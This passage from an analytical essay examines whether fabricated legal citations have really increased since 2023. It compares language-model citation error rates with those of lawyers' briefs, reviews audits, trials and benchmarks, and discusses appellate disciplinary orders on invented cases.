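Courts have written about fabricated citations far more often since 2023. The public tracker that Demir cites listed 2,203 matters in October 2026. Filings may contain more bad citations than they used to, or people may be noticing more of them. The second explanation, the visibility hypothesis, is plausible because lawyers misquoted and misdescribed authority long before chatbots, and courts seldom rebuked them for it in writing.

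After *Mata*, everyone who handles a brief had more reason to check its citations. Opposing lawyers learned that courts would reimburse the hours they spent exposing fake ones. Federal magistrate judge Braswell uses AI to vet court documents. She told MIT Technology Review, in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), that she has learned to recognize language models' prose. She also sometimes spots invented cases and quotations. Software companies now sell citation checkers to law firms. LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025) describes one that links every citation in a brief to its source, so the signing lawyer can review anything the software flags.

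Judges also have more reason to write about what they find. Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst of New York found that five cases cited in a motion did not exist. Bloomberg Government reports that he felt there was "no choice but to survey the case law" on lawyers' misuse of AI. Ten years earlier, a judge might have assumed a typing error and moved on. These decisions are easier to find too. Westlaw has added a heading for the use of AI to its subject index, and UNC Law Library counted 54 entries under it by June 2026.

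Liu and colleagues' checker found human errors in briefs from before 2022, which is direct evidence that new tools expose old mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) argues instead that judges have always dealt with citation errors and that AI has increased their volume. A count of reported cases can't show which explanation is right, because it would rise whether lawyers made more errors or new tools caught more of them.

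### Four factors behind every count

The number of decisions in a year depends on four things:

decisions = filings × error rate × chance of detection × chance of a written decision

The error rate here is the share of filings with at least one bad citation. In the hypothetical figures below, each row after the first triples one factor and holds the others constant.

| Change | Filings | Error rate | Chance of detection | Chance of a written decision | Decisions |
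|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.2% | 25% | 20% | 10 |
| More filings | 300,000 | 0.2% | 25% | 20% | 30 |
| More errors | 100,000 | 0.6% | 25% | 20% | 30 |
| More detection | 100,000 | 0.2% | 75% | 20% | 30 |
| More written decisions | 100,000 | 0.2% | 25% | 60% | 30 |

You cannot tell the four changes apart from the last column alone. The effects of smaller changes also multiply. If filings rose by half and both chances doubled, the ten decisions would become 60 without any change in the error rate.

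Greater visibility can't increase a count without limit, though, because the chances of detection and reporting can't exceed 100%. In the first row, one bad filing in 20 leads to a decision, so perfect detection and reporting could multiply the decisions by 20 at most. Greater visibility can explain more of the increase if visibility was lower to begin with.

Of the four factors, only filings have good public data. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that self-represented people outside prison filed about 23,000 federal suits a year from 2005 to 2022 and 41,490 in 2025. Those figures come from Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), which also counts the docket entries in the first 180 days of such cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the number per court was 158% above its average before language models. Docket entries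 include judges' orders as well as the parties' papers, so this is only a rough guide to how much people were filing.

The documents may also contain more citations. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored self-represented plaintiffs' complaints on features typical of AI prose, such as even sentence lengths and certain vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court form, those flagged as AI-like had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 before ChatGPT. Even if the error rate per citation stays the same, more citations mean more filings with at least one mistake.

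These increases matter, but they are too small to explain how US courts went from almost no decisions about invented cases to hundreds a year. They explain even less of the growth in decisions involving lawyers. Cohen-Sasson found that suits filed by represented plaintiffs fell by 3.2% after ChatGPT's release, from an average of 31,654 a quarter to 30,637. Lawyers might be filing more briefs in each suit, but the increase would have to be enormous to account for that growth.

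A change in who files can also raise the overall error rate without anyone becoming less careful. Cohen-Sasson put the self-represented share of federal civil suits at 11.33% before ChatGPT and 16.94% after it. Suppose bad citations appear in 2% of filings by self-represented people and 0.2% of filings by lawyers. The overall rate would rise by about a quarter, from 0.40% to 0.51%, although neither group's rate had changed. Researchers should therefore report the two groups separately.

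### What the lack of older cases proves

How easily a citation error is detected depends heavily on its type. In any decade, anyone who looked up a nonexistent case would have failed to find it. If such citations had been common, there should be many recorded complaints about them from opponents and judges.

Suppose that before 2023 about 200 filings a year cited an invented case, and that one in 20 of them led to a written decision. Ten years would have produced about 100 decisions, but the only clear example found so far is the 2009 order from Puerto Rico. If that were the only one, just one in 2,000 of these filings would have led to a decision, which seems far too low when opponents gain by finding the fake. Nobody has searched the older record thoroughly, and a good search might turn up 20 decisions, but that would still be only one for every 100 filings.

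A fabricated citation is found only if someone checks it. Chief Magistrate Judge Vera Scanlon recalled a brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. A busy judge who already agreed with the argument might never have looked them up.

A brief with more fake citations is more likely to be caught. If a reader has a 10% chance of catching each fake independently, a brief with one has a 10% chance of exposure, and a brief with ten has a 65% chance. Bloomberg Government describes a Texas brief in which the only real case was one that opposing counsel had supplied. Such a brief would have attracted attention in 1995 as surely as in 2025. The lack of older complaints is therefore strong evidence that briefs full of invented cases were rare, but weaker evidence that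 lawyers rarely slipped in a single one.

Misquotation and misrepresented authority are much easier to miss than fabricated cases, because the cited case exists. In medical papers, about 8% of citations are to sources that don't support the claim at all, and journals published such papers for decades with little complaint. Lawyers could have made these errors at a similar rate without leaving much of a record.

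The fake cases have probably also improved detection of these subtler faults. A judge who finds one invented decision has good reason to read everything else the brief cites, and may then notice an overstated holding that they would otherwise have missed. Rulings about misrepresented authority could therefore increase even if lawyers misdescribed cases no more often than before. The visibility hypothesis is weak for nonexistent citations but could explain much of the increase in these other types of error.

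Whether a reader catches a case-name mismatch depends on how they look up the case. The reporter number leads to the wrong decision, so the reader notices the error at once. A search by name finds the right decision, and the reader may never check the number.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by running the same version of one citation checker on random samples of filings from before and after 2023. Both samples would need the same mix of courts, document types, and represented and self-represented parties. Human reviewers would then examine each flagged citation without being told the filing's date. A citation dated 2024 would still reveal its period, but showing reviewers one citation at a time would hide most other clues. The case database would need to cover both periods equally, because missing recent decisions would look like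 a rise in invented ones.

Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the citations that the checker had passed. That would give them its recall, the share of real errors it finds, as well as its precision, the share of its alarms that are real errors. The number of errors then follows:

errors ≈ alarms × precision ÷ recall

If a checker's precision and recall are the same in both periods, they cancel out of the comparison, so even a mediocre checker can measure the change.

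Human review is essential because current checkers raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents; 33 of the references had problems. RefChecker missed the fewest, catching 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. At those rates, if only one reference in 100 were bad, which may be closer to the share in ordinary documents, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Legal checkers can do better. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 76% of the alarms from Anthropic's Claude Code were correct, though it found only 63% of the errors. But the researchers had planted errors in half of the brief excerpts. Errors are scarcer in real filings, so a smaller share of its alarms would be correct there.

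The sample would have to be fairly large. If the share of filings with an invented case rose from one in 1,000 to one in 200, researchers would need about 3,000 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a doubling from one in 1,000 to one in 500, they would need more than 23,000 from each period.

No published court study appears to use this design. The closest is part of a study by Shah and Levy, who ran one detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before the spread of language models. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. But the detector tests for AI-written prose, not bad citations, so it could flag a complaint with flawless citations and miss one that cites an invented case. The study shows that people are using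 AI to write complaints and that a before-and-after sample of court documents is feasible.

### The audit of medical references

*Fabricated citations*, a 2026 research letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, comes closer to the missing court study, but for medical publishing. It audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated January 2023 to February 2026. For the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to each article in that index, software compared the title in the reference with the article the identifier led to. After filtering out formatting problems, partly with a language model, it searched four databases for the remaining titles. A title that appeared in none counted as fabricated, while a real title with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error.

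The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (up to February 18), about ten times the 2023 level. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports a twelvefold rise, apparently because it counts fabricated references instead of papers. Fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two fabricated references, but in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team verified were fake.

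Greater vigilance among editors can't explain this increase, because the same software checked papers from every year. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Counting only corrections and retractions would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

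Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the software's verdict and estimated its precision at 91%. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged entries would be false alarms. If these were spread evenly across the papers, they would account for roughly 1.5 per 10,000 in every year. Subtracting them would remove a large part of the 2023 figure but only a tiny part of the 2025 one, so the true increase would be closer to twentyfold.

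The audit did not measure what share of the fakes it caught. This makes the totals uncertain, but it would create a false trend only if the software had become much better at catching fakes over the three years. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes could have had some effect. They also can't say how many of the fakes came from language models and how many from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

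The audit's recall may well be low. It left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented article has no identifier of its own, so many fakes were probably in the excluded group. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated by August 2025. The late-2025 rate in the *Lancet* audit was about 0.013% of verified references, roughly 20 times lower. Part of the gap may be due to overcounting by Zhao and colleagues, who estimated an excess statistically and did not confirm each fake.

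The *Lancet* audit starts in January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release, which is its biggest limitation for a before-and-after comparison. Papers typically took 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so many of the early 2023 papers were written without ChatGPT. That makes 2023 a reasonable but imperfect baseline.

Zhao and colleagues do have earlier data. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from PubMed Central and three archives of unpublished papers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN). Some real references always fail such a search because of garbled titles or gaps in the databases. That failure rate stayed fairly stable through late 2022, so the researchers used it as the baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. The excess rose most steeply from mid-2024, and by August 2025 it was 0.39% of references on arXiv and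 1.91% on SSRN, which includes law papers. The method assumes that ordinary failures would have continued at the old rate, which nobody can verify directly, but a sudden, simultaneous rise in failures across four differently built collections would be hard to explain without AI.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller study with more hand checking, supports the same conclusion. It examined computing education papers and confirmed 30 hallucinated references, all from the newest part of its collection. At one conference, the number rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

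These results make it much more likely that nonexistent citations in court have really increased. Lawyers and litigants use the same kinds of chatbots as scientists, and invented references became more common in science even when researchers held detection constant. But we can't assume that the increase in court is the same size. Lawyers might check their citations more carefully than scientists do, because they can be fined and because opposing lawyers have a stronger motive than peer reviewers to look citations up. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in legal filings, because they think law lacks science's means of verification. That is doubtful for published US decisions, which have reporter numbers and citators, but it does apply to self-represented litigants who can't afford the databases.

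The medical audit tested only whether each source existed, not whether it supported the claim, so it also provides no evidence about misquotation or misrepresented authority.

### Estimating the decisions that every list missed

Researchers can estimate how many court decisions nobody has listed by comparing two independent lists. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries, the estimated total is

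N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ overlap

Suppose one list has 800 decisions, another has 600, and 400 appear on both. The second list contains half of the first list's decisions, so it presumably contains about half of all decisions, which would put the total at about 1,200. The two lists together cover 1,000 different decisions, so both missed about 200.

UNC's June 2026 figures include 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, but not how many appear on both. The estimated total depends heavily on that overlap. If 700 decisions appeared on both, the total would be about 1,010, including some 26 that both services had missed. If only 500 did, the total would be about 1,420, including about 230 that both had missed.

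The formula also assumes that appearing on one list makes a decision no more likely to appear on the other. Lexis and Westlaw probably violate this assumption, since both can find a prominent federal opinion more easily than an obscure state order. Suppose there are 600 federal and 600 state decisions, and each service independently finds 90% of the federal ones and 10% of the state ones. Each list then has 600 entries, with 492 in common. The formula gives a total of about 730, but the true total is 1,200. Separate estimates for federal and state decisions would give the right answer in this example, but not if the services also copied from each other or relied on the same news reports. If the two lists were instead designed to cover different courts, they would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high.

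Before doing the calculation, someone would also have to match the entries by hand and apply one definition to both lists. A single lawsuit can produce several decisions, and the services may disagree about what counts as a suspected hallucination.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only decisions that judges wrote. A fake citation that nobody noticed can't appear on either list, so the overlap contains no information about it. Macintosh Zheng points out, about the Canadian count, that this kind of research can't detect citations that the judge and both parties missed. The overlap method estimates the number of decisions on the left side of the four-factor formula, not the error rate.

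To get from decisions to an error rate, researchers need to know how many filings courts received, how many citations those filings contained, and how many of those citations somebody checked. The US federal courts also don't keep a central count of AI-related sanctions. In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, proposes requiring them to report one. The courts' administrative office already has to publish yearly figures on certain sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases, and Roberts would extend that duty to AI misuse.

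Such reports would make the count of sanctions more complete, but would still omit every filing that someone checked and found to be free of errors. A court could count these by having clerks check a random 1% of filings and record every result.

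## Comparing model and human error rates on the same measure

No court has run such a check. The closest substitute is to compare citations that language models wrote on request with citations in briefs filed before 2022. Liu and colleagues published data on both, so the same definition of error can be applied to each.

### Eight ChatGPT models and 92 drafting prompts

Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained citations made up by AI, and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees. It includes her reasons, such as a joint bank account that only covers the expenses of a family of five, and an instruction to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 (late 2025). Each model had been the default in the free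 version of ChatGPT, so people without lawyers were likely to use it.

The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document if each model answered each prompt once. The researchers checked them all in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case, or if its case name differed from the name Westlaw gives for that volume and page. Their example is *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. That volume and page exist, but they belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

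This definition covers nonexistent citations and case-name mismatches. It leaves out wrong pincites, misquotations and misrepresented authority, so the rates are minimums for overall citation error.

GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large between the two later models (p = 0.001). Newer models also put more citations in each document, so each document would contain more hallucinated ones even if the rate had stayed the same.

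Models remember obscure cases less well, but obscurity alone doesn't explain the increase for GPT-5.1. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations. The median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105, yet they made the fewest errors. These medians may mislead, because an invented case presumably has no citation count. If GPT-3.5 tried to cite obscure cases and got them wrong, those attempts would be missing from its median.

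The prompts may be harder than ordinary legal drafting, since they all came from filings that had gone wrong. Liu and colleagues also don't mention giving the models web search, which ChatGPT used by default by mid-2025. Both points suggest that ordinary users of GPT-5.1 saw a bad citation rate below 6.57%. But the prompts use correct legal terms. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without legal training often describe their claims in everyday language or start from popular misconceptions, and that this plausibly leads to more hallucinations.

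### The same definition applied to older briefs

The human side of the comparison is the 17 slips that an AI agent exposed in excerpts from federal appeal briefs. Three of them meet the definition, all because of a wrong volume number:

- 216 F.3d 659, where the writer meant volume 276
- 587 U.S. 460, where the writer meant volume 567
- 624 F.3d at 1144, where the writer meant volume 642

The other 14 do not count, though the seven misspelled party names are less clear-cut. "Plyer v. Doe" doesn't literally match *Plyler v. Doe*, but the citation still leads to the right decision, and Liu and colleagues' example of a mismatch involves a completely different name.

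The agent read either about 1,260 citations, if it worked only on the test portion of the dataset, or about 4,200, if it read every excerpt. The human error rate is therefore

3 ÷ 1,260 = 0.24%, or 3 ÷ 4,200 = 0.07%

The human error rate doubles if a checker also counts the three citations that Liu and colleagues couldn't find on Westlaw. A strict checker would count them because, as printed, none of them leads to the intended case.

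| Who wrote the citations | Wrong under the definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | | about 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | | 6.57% |
| Best GPT-4o release | | 1.23% |
| Lawyers before 2022, strict count | 6 of 1,260 | 0.48% |
| | 6 of 4,200 | 0.14% |
| Lawyers before 2022, clear slips only | 3 of 1,260 | 0.24% |
| | 3 of 4,200 | 0.07% |

If only the clear slips are counted, GPT-5.1's rate is 27 to 92 times the lawyers' rate, and the best GPT-4o release's rate is 5 to 17 times the lawyers' rate.

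The lawyers' error rate is based on only three errors in 1,260 citations. If errors occur independently, that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.70%. For the strict count of six, the upper limit is about 1.0%. The GPT-4o rate is also uncertain. If that release wrote around 1,000 citations, the average for the eight models, then 1.23% means about 12 errors, and the true rate could be as low as 0.6%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 therefore clearly did worse than the lawyers, but there is some doubt about whether GPT-4o did.

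The human count is also a minimum, because the planted errors could have hidden human ones and the agent ran out of steps in 29.5% of the test excerpts. Correcting for both problems would raise the human error rate from 0.24% to only roughly 0.4%, even if the agent had checked nothing in the excerpts it didn't finish.

### Finished briefs against raw drafts

The main flaw in this comparison is that the lawyers had finished their briefs and the models had not. Before a federal appeal brief is filed, its author has normally reread it, and a colleague or assistant may have looked up the citations. Liu and colleagues took the models' text exactly as it came. The two stages are related as follows:

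filed error rate = draft error rate × (1 − share of errors caught before filing)

Someone would have to catch 96% of the bad citations in a GPT-5.1 draft to bring it down to the lawyers' error rate of 0.24%. The figure is 81% for the best GPT-4o release and 99% for GPT-3.5.

The formula can also estimate the error rate in lawyers' drafts before checking. If checking removed half of the wrong names and numbers, the drafts had an error rate of about 0.5%. If it removed 90%, the rate was 2.4%, about twice that of the best GPT-4o release. No one seems to have counted the errors in lawyers' drafts. There are probably very few when a lawyer copies each citation from a database, but there may be more when the lawyer types from notes or reuses an old brief.

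The human sample consists of federal appeal briefs, while many of the filings with AI errors that the prompts were based on came from people without lawyers. A fairer human baseline for the fee-waiver objection would be similar objections that self-represented plaintiffs wrote before ChatGPT, but nobody has checked those.

The definition also counts a mistyped volume number and an invented case as the same error. All three of the lawyers' clear slips refer to real decisions. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-5.1's errors were invented cases, so the ratio of 27 to 92 applies only to both types combined. The lawyers' count for invented cases alone is zero, so that ratio can't be calculated.

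A better experiment would give the same prompts to lawyers with database access and collect their work both as a first draft and after checking. Other lawyers would then check the models' drafts under the same time limit. A few hundred citations from each group would be enough to distinguish GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% from a human draft rate of 0.5%, but distinguishing GPT-4o's 1.23% from 0.5% would take about 2,500 from each.

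### Trials that compare people with and without AI

One randomized trial comes fairly close to this design because it compares finished work done with and without AI. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2024 experiment in which 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan were given six assignments, including a client email, a legal memo, a motion and a nondisclosure agreement. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering but had no legal database to draw on, and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before answering.

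Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that researchers found four hallucinations in work done without AI, three in work done with Vincent AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. Each group had at most 254 assignments, so the rates were at least about 1.6, 1.2 and 4.3 hallucinations per 100 assignments.

The four hallucinations in the group without AI are the most interesting, since the term normally describes a model's mistake. Law360 describes the hallucinations as made-up facts, so these four may not be citations. The students could have misremembered cases or misread documents, or some might have used a chatbot despite the rules. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a reviewer who applies the same test to people's work will find some errors there too.

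vLex, the company that makes Vincent AI, advertised the result in a subheading of *Ready for Primetime* (2025), claiming that its product produced "even fewer than humans". The claim rests on three hallucinations with Vincent AI against four without AI, which is no evidence of a difference. The larger gap between o1-preview and no AI, 11 hallucinations to 4, is also uncertain. If each of those 15 hallucinations were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

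Still, 11 is less than three times four, while GPT-5.1's rate was at least 27 times that of the older briefs. Part of the difference may be because students read and corrected what o1-preview gave them. But the trial also used a different model, a broader definition of hallucination and some assignments that need few citations, so it can't show how much of the gap came from comparing drafts with finished briefs.

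LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools raised the overall quality of the students' work on four of the six assignments, mainly in clarity and organization, but the evidence on accuracy was mixed. A reader could easily find the AI-assisted memos better written and not notice that those written with o1-preview contained more fabrications.

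Two other trials had control groups, but neither reports a count of bad citations. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis, which found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a trial with about 100 students that four Minnesota professors published in April 2026. Students who used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start wrote better memos summarizing a rule of law, but the professors had supplied the five sources for the memo, so the students had little need to look for cases.

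Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published in October 2025, used practicing lawyers as the control group. Six large law firms helped write 200 questions about US law. A separate firm supplied lawyers to answer them within two weeks, using any tool except generative AI. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT answered the same questions in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and format 10%.

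The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) compares the 69% with the products' accuracy scores of 78% to 81%. This exaggerates the gap because 69% is the lawyers' weighted total. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks for brevity. They received fewer zeros than the products, but their short answers often left out points in the reference answer.

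These scores are a poor measure of fabricated citations. An answer that cited an invented case would presumably lose marks for its sources, but so would one that cited a real but weak case. Vals AI also excluded two tasks close to what Schwartz asked ChatGPT to do in *Mata*: finding material to support a particular argument, and generating formatted citations.

The choice of products may also have favored AI. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals AI study chose not to take part in this one. At least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Even so, the study is good evidence that by mid-2025 AI products with access to sources could answer research questions about as well as lawyers working without AI, and possibly better. This doesn't mean that the products invented citations less often than the lawyers did.

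### Percentages that count something else

Articles about fake citations often quote much higher error rates for legal AI, but most of those rates count wrong answers. The best known come from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, who asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about US federal cases. LLRX gives hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2, while Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the highest rate as 82%. An error could be a misstatement of what a real case held, which would not count as a hallucinated citation under Liu and colleagues' definition.

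For questions about holdings, even these high error rates were too low. The original test asked the model each question twice and counted an error only if the answers contradicted each other, so a repeated mistake passed. Liu and colleagues took 300 of the answers for their own dataset, preferring ones that had passed, and checked them by hand. The original test had passed 115 of the 300, but only 42 passed the hand check.

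The range of 17% to 33% for commercial research tools comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues. In May 2024 they tested Lexis+ AI, which hallucinated on 17% of queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%.

A rate per query can't be converted into a rate per citation. If each answer had five citations and each citation had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, 18% of answers would contain at least one bad citation. But an answer can also be wrong when all five citations exist, so the 17% rate per query for Lexis+ AI is compatible with almost no invented citations or with several in every hundred. Counting per document would make the human error rate look high too. At 1.3% per citation, the higher estimate for human slips of every kind, 69% of average-length appeal briefs would contain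 an error. That is about four times the Lexis+ AI rate, but it doesn't mean that lawyers are four times worse.

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) count citations in *LegalCiteBench*, but they test whether models can name the authorities that a court cited. They turned each of 1,000 recent US opinions into a lawyer's research question and put the questions to 21 models without search tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 6.8 out of 100.

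A real and relevant case scored nothing if the judge had not cited it, so this does not mean that the model invented 93% of its citations. A human expert working from memory would probably do badly as well. Chen, Yin and Zhou also measured how often a model still named a specific case or citation when it scored 40 or less. This figure was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. The prompt told the models to act as research experts and list the citations directly, which did little to encourage them to decline. When the researchers explicitly invited uncertainty, the models produced fewer confident fabrications but no more correct citations.

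A benchmark from Colombia shows how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) examined 5,140 numbered laws and other legal norms that 15 models had cited from memory. Of these, 1.6% did not exist, and another 45.2% were real but did not support the answer. The error rate is therefore 1.6% if only nonexistent sources count, and 46.8% if misrepresented authority counts too. Liu and colleagues' definition would include the nonexistent norms but miss nearly all of the real ones that did not support the answer.

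GPT-5.4 classified the answers, and a legal team checked a sample of its verdicts on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation, agreeing with 91% of them. Accuracy varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 cited the correct norm 90.3% of the time, and the weakest model 23.1%. Favoritism probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's lead, because when the legal team compared scores for overall quality, they found that it had marked its own answers more harshly than those of most other models.

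GPT-5.4's remaining 9.7% looks close to the 8% of claims in medical papers that cite a source that doesn't support them at all, but medical authors could open the articles they cited, while the models had to answer questions about Colombian law from memory. The questions also required unusually exact references. Some of the hardest were about which article of a 2022 law on conciliation covers a particular duty. A Colombian lawyer would look that up, and a model with web search could do the same.

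Hallucination rates also vary with the type of authority. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that models hallucinated 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned but only 14.8% of the laws. A law graduate judged each one. Giving the models the relevant laws along with worked examples lowered the rate for every model tested. Rates vary by place too. LLRX describes a study of 2024 models that posed the same legal scenarios in several cities and found hallucination rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. An average for "AI in law" therefore depends heavily on which country's law the test covers and how many of its questions involve case law.

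### Models from the second half of 2026

Most of these figures are now out of date, and even GPT-5.1 is about a year old. No published study seems to have measured how often models released since July 2026 invent citations when drafting legal documents.

The nearest result comes from Demir's October 2026 test, on the questions whose right answer was "none of these". The models included GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini did best of the six text-generating models but still picked a wrong holding on 37.8% of those questions. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, did worst, at 85.6%. The newer models may be better at recognizing that none of the options fits, but they were also allowed a little reasoning, which GPT-4o-mini cannot do.

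Models could not invent a case in Demir's test, because every holding they could choose came from a real decision. Their errors are closest to misrepresented authority, and the 37.8% applies only to questions where none of the holdings was correct. Models can lower that figure by answering "none of these" more often. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option and writes no text, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of those questions. But it also answered "none of these" in 26.2% of the questions where a correct holding was available, while the text-generating models all did so less than 8% of the time.

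GPT-5.1 was newer than GPT-4o but had more than five times its error rate, so a later release date is weak evidence of more accurate citations. It is still reasonable to expect the newest models to invent fewer cases than GPT-5.1 did, especially when they can search, and GPT-5.4's lead in the Colombian test suggests the same. Getting a 2026 figure to compare with the lawyers' 0.07% to 0.48% would require rerunning Liu and colleagues' prompts on current models, with search switched on and off.

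## Deciding whether AI errors differ in kind

Comparing error rates can't show whether a mistyped volume number and an invented case are the same sort of mistake. Judges have had to decide that, because lawyers who cite invented cases often say they made a typing error. The answer can depend on whether one looks at the citation itself, the process that produced it or the fault of the person who filed it.

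### Telling a slip from an invention

The fullest attempt to decide whether AI errors differ in kind is the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order arising from an asylum appeal. Mike Sethi, who signed the opening brief, cited two cases that do not exist. He later called the citations typographical errors and asked the court to replace them with two real cases.

| Cited in the brief | Offered as the intended case |
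|---|---|
| "Eduardo v. Garland", 28 F.4th 742 (2022) | *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198 (2022) |
| "Lay v. Holder", 729 F.3d 962 (2013) | *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098 (2014) |

The names sound alike, but the volumes and pages are all different, and so is the year of the second case. The replacement cases also didn't support the brief. Sethi had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate a fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, describing those in an earlier case as having "little probative value". Sethi had cited "Lay" on affidavits from absent witnesses. *Lai* doesn't mention affidavits, so he asked to change that word in the brief to "corroboration". Correcting a mistyped citation doesn't normally require rewriting the argument.

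The judges in effect applied the traceability test and found the errors "not plausibly typographical". They also found the "Eduardo" citation, with the same volume and page, in another of Sethi's briefs. A writer is very unlikely to mistype a name, volume and page the same way twice. One of the firm's writers may have copied the citation from one brief to the other, or a model may have generated it twice.

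The court allowed more room for honest mistakes with quotations, since a citation can end up beside the wrong sentence when a lawyer rearranges a paragraph. Sethi attributed to *Kamalthas v. INS* a sentence from another real decision, *Shrestha v. Holder*. That looks like this kind of mistake, but he never claimed it was, so the judges didn't decide whether it would have excused him.

The Fourth Circuit's *In re Eric Chibueze Nwaubani* (2026) concerns a similar excuse. Nwaubani had cited three nonexistent cases in an employment discrimination appeal. He denied using AI and said he had meant to cite other cases. For "Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Jackson" he offered *Nationwide v. Darden*, a Supreme Court decision on a federal employee benefits law. For a "Glencore" case he offered an administrative proceeding against a company of that name. For "In re Acres Properties" he offered two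 cases, one about an injury at a horse farm and the other a civil rights suit. If two unrelated cases are equally likely sources of an error, there is little reason to believe that either is the source. The court noted that the real citations differed materially from the fake ones and that the real cases had little to do with the appeal.

These courts made slips of their own. The Fourth Circuit's notice to Nwaubani listed *Darden* as a nonexistent case when the court meant "Jackson". He argued that this had denied him fair notice, but his reply showed that he had understood which case was meant. The Ninth Circuit's order once places a California decision, *Noland*, in volume 336 of a series, but elsewhere correctly gives volume 114. It also swaps two error rates from the study by Magesh and colleagues, attributing 17% to Westlaw's AI tool and 33% to Lexis. In *Fletcher*, Elrod cites page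 151 of *Mata*, which begins on page 443, and almost certainly meant 451. A reader can correct each of these errors from the surrounding text or the source, but has nothing from which to correct "Eduardo".

### The case for a difference

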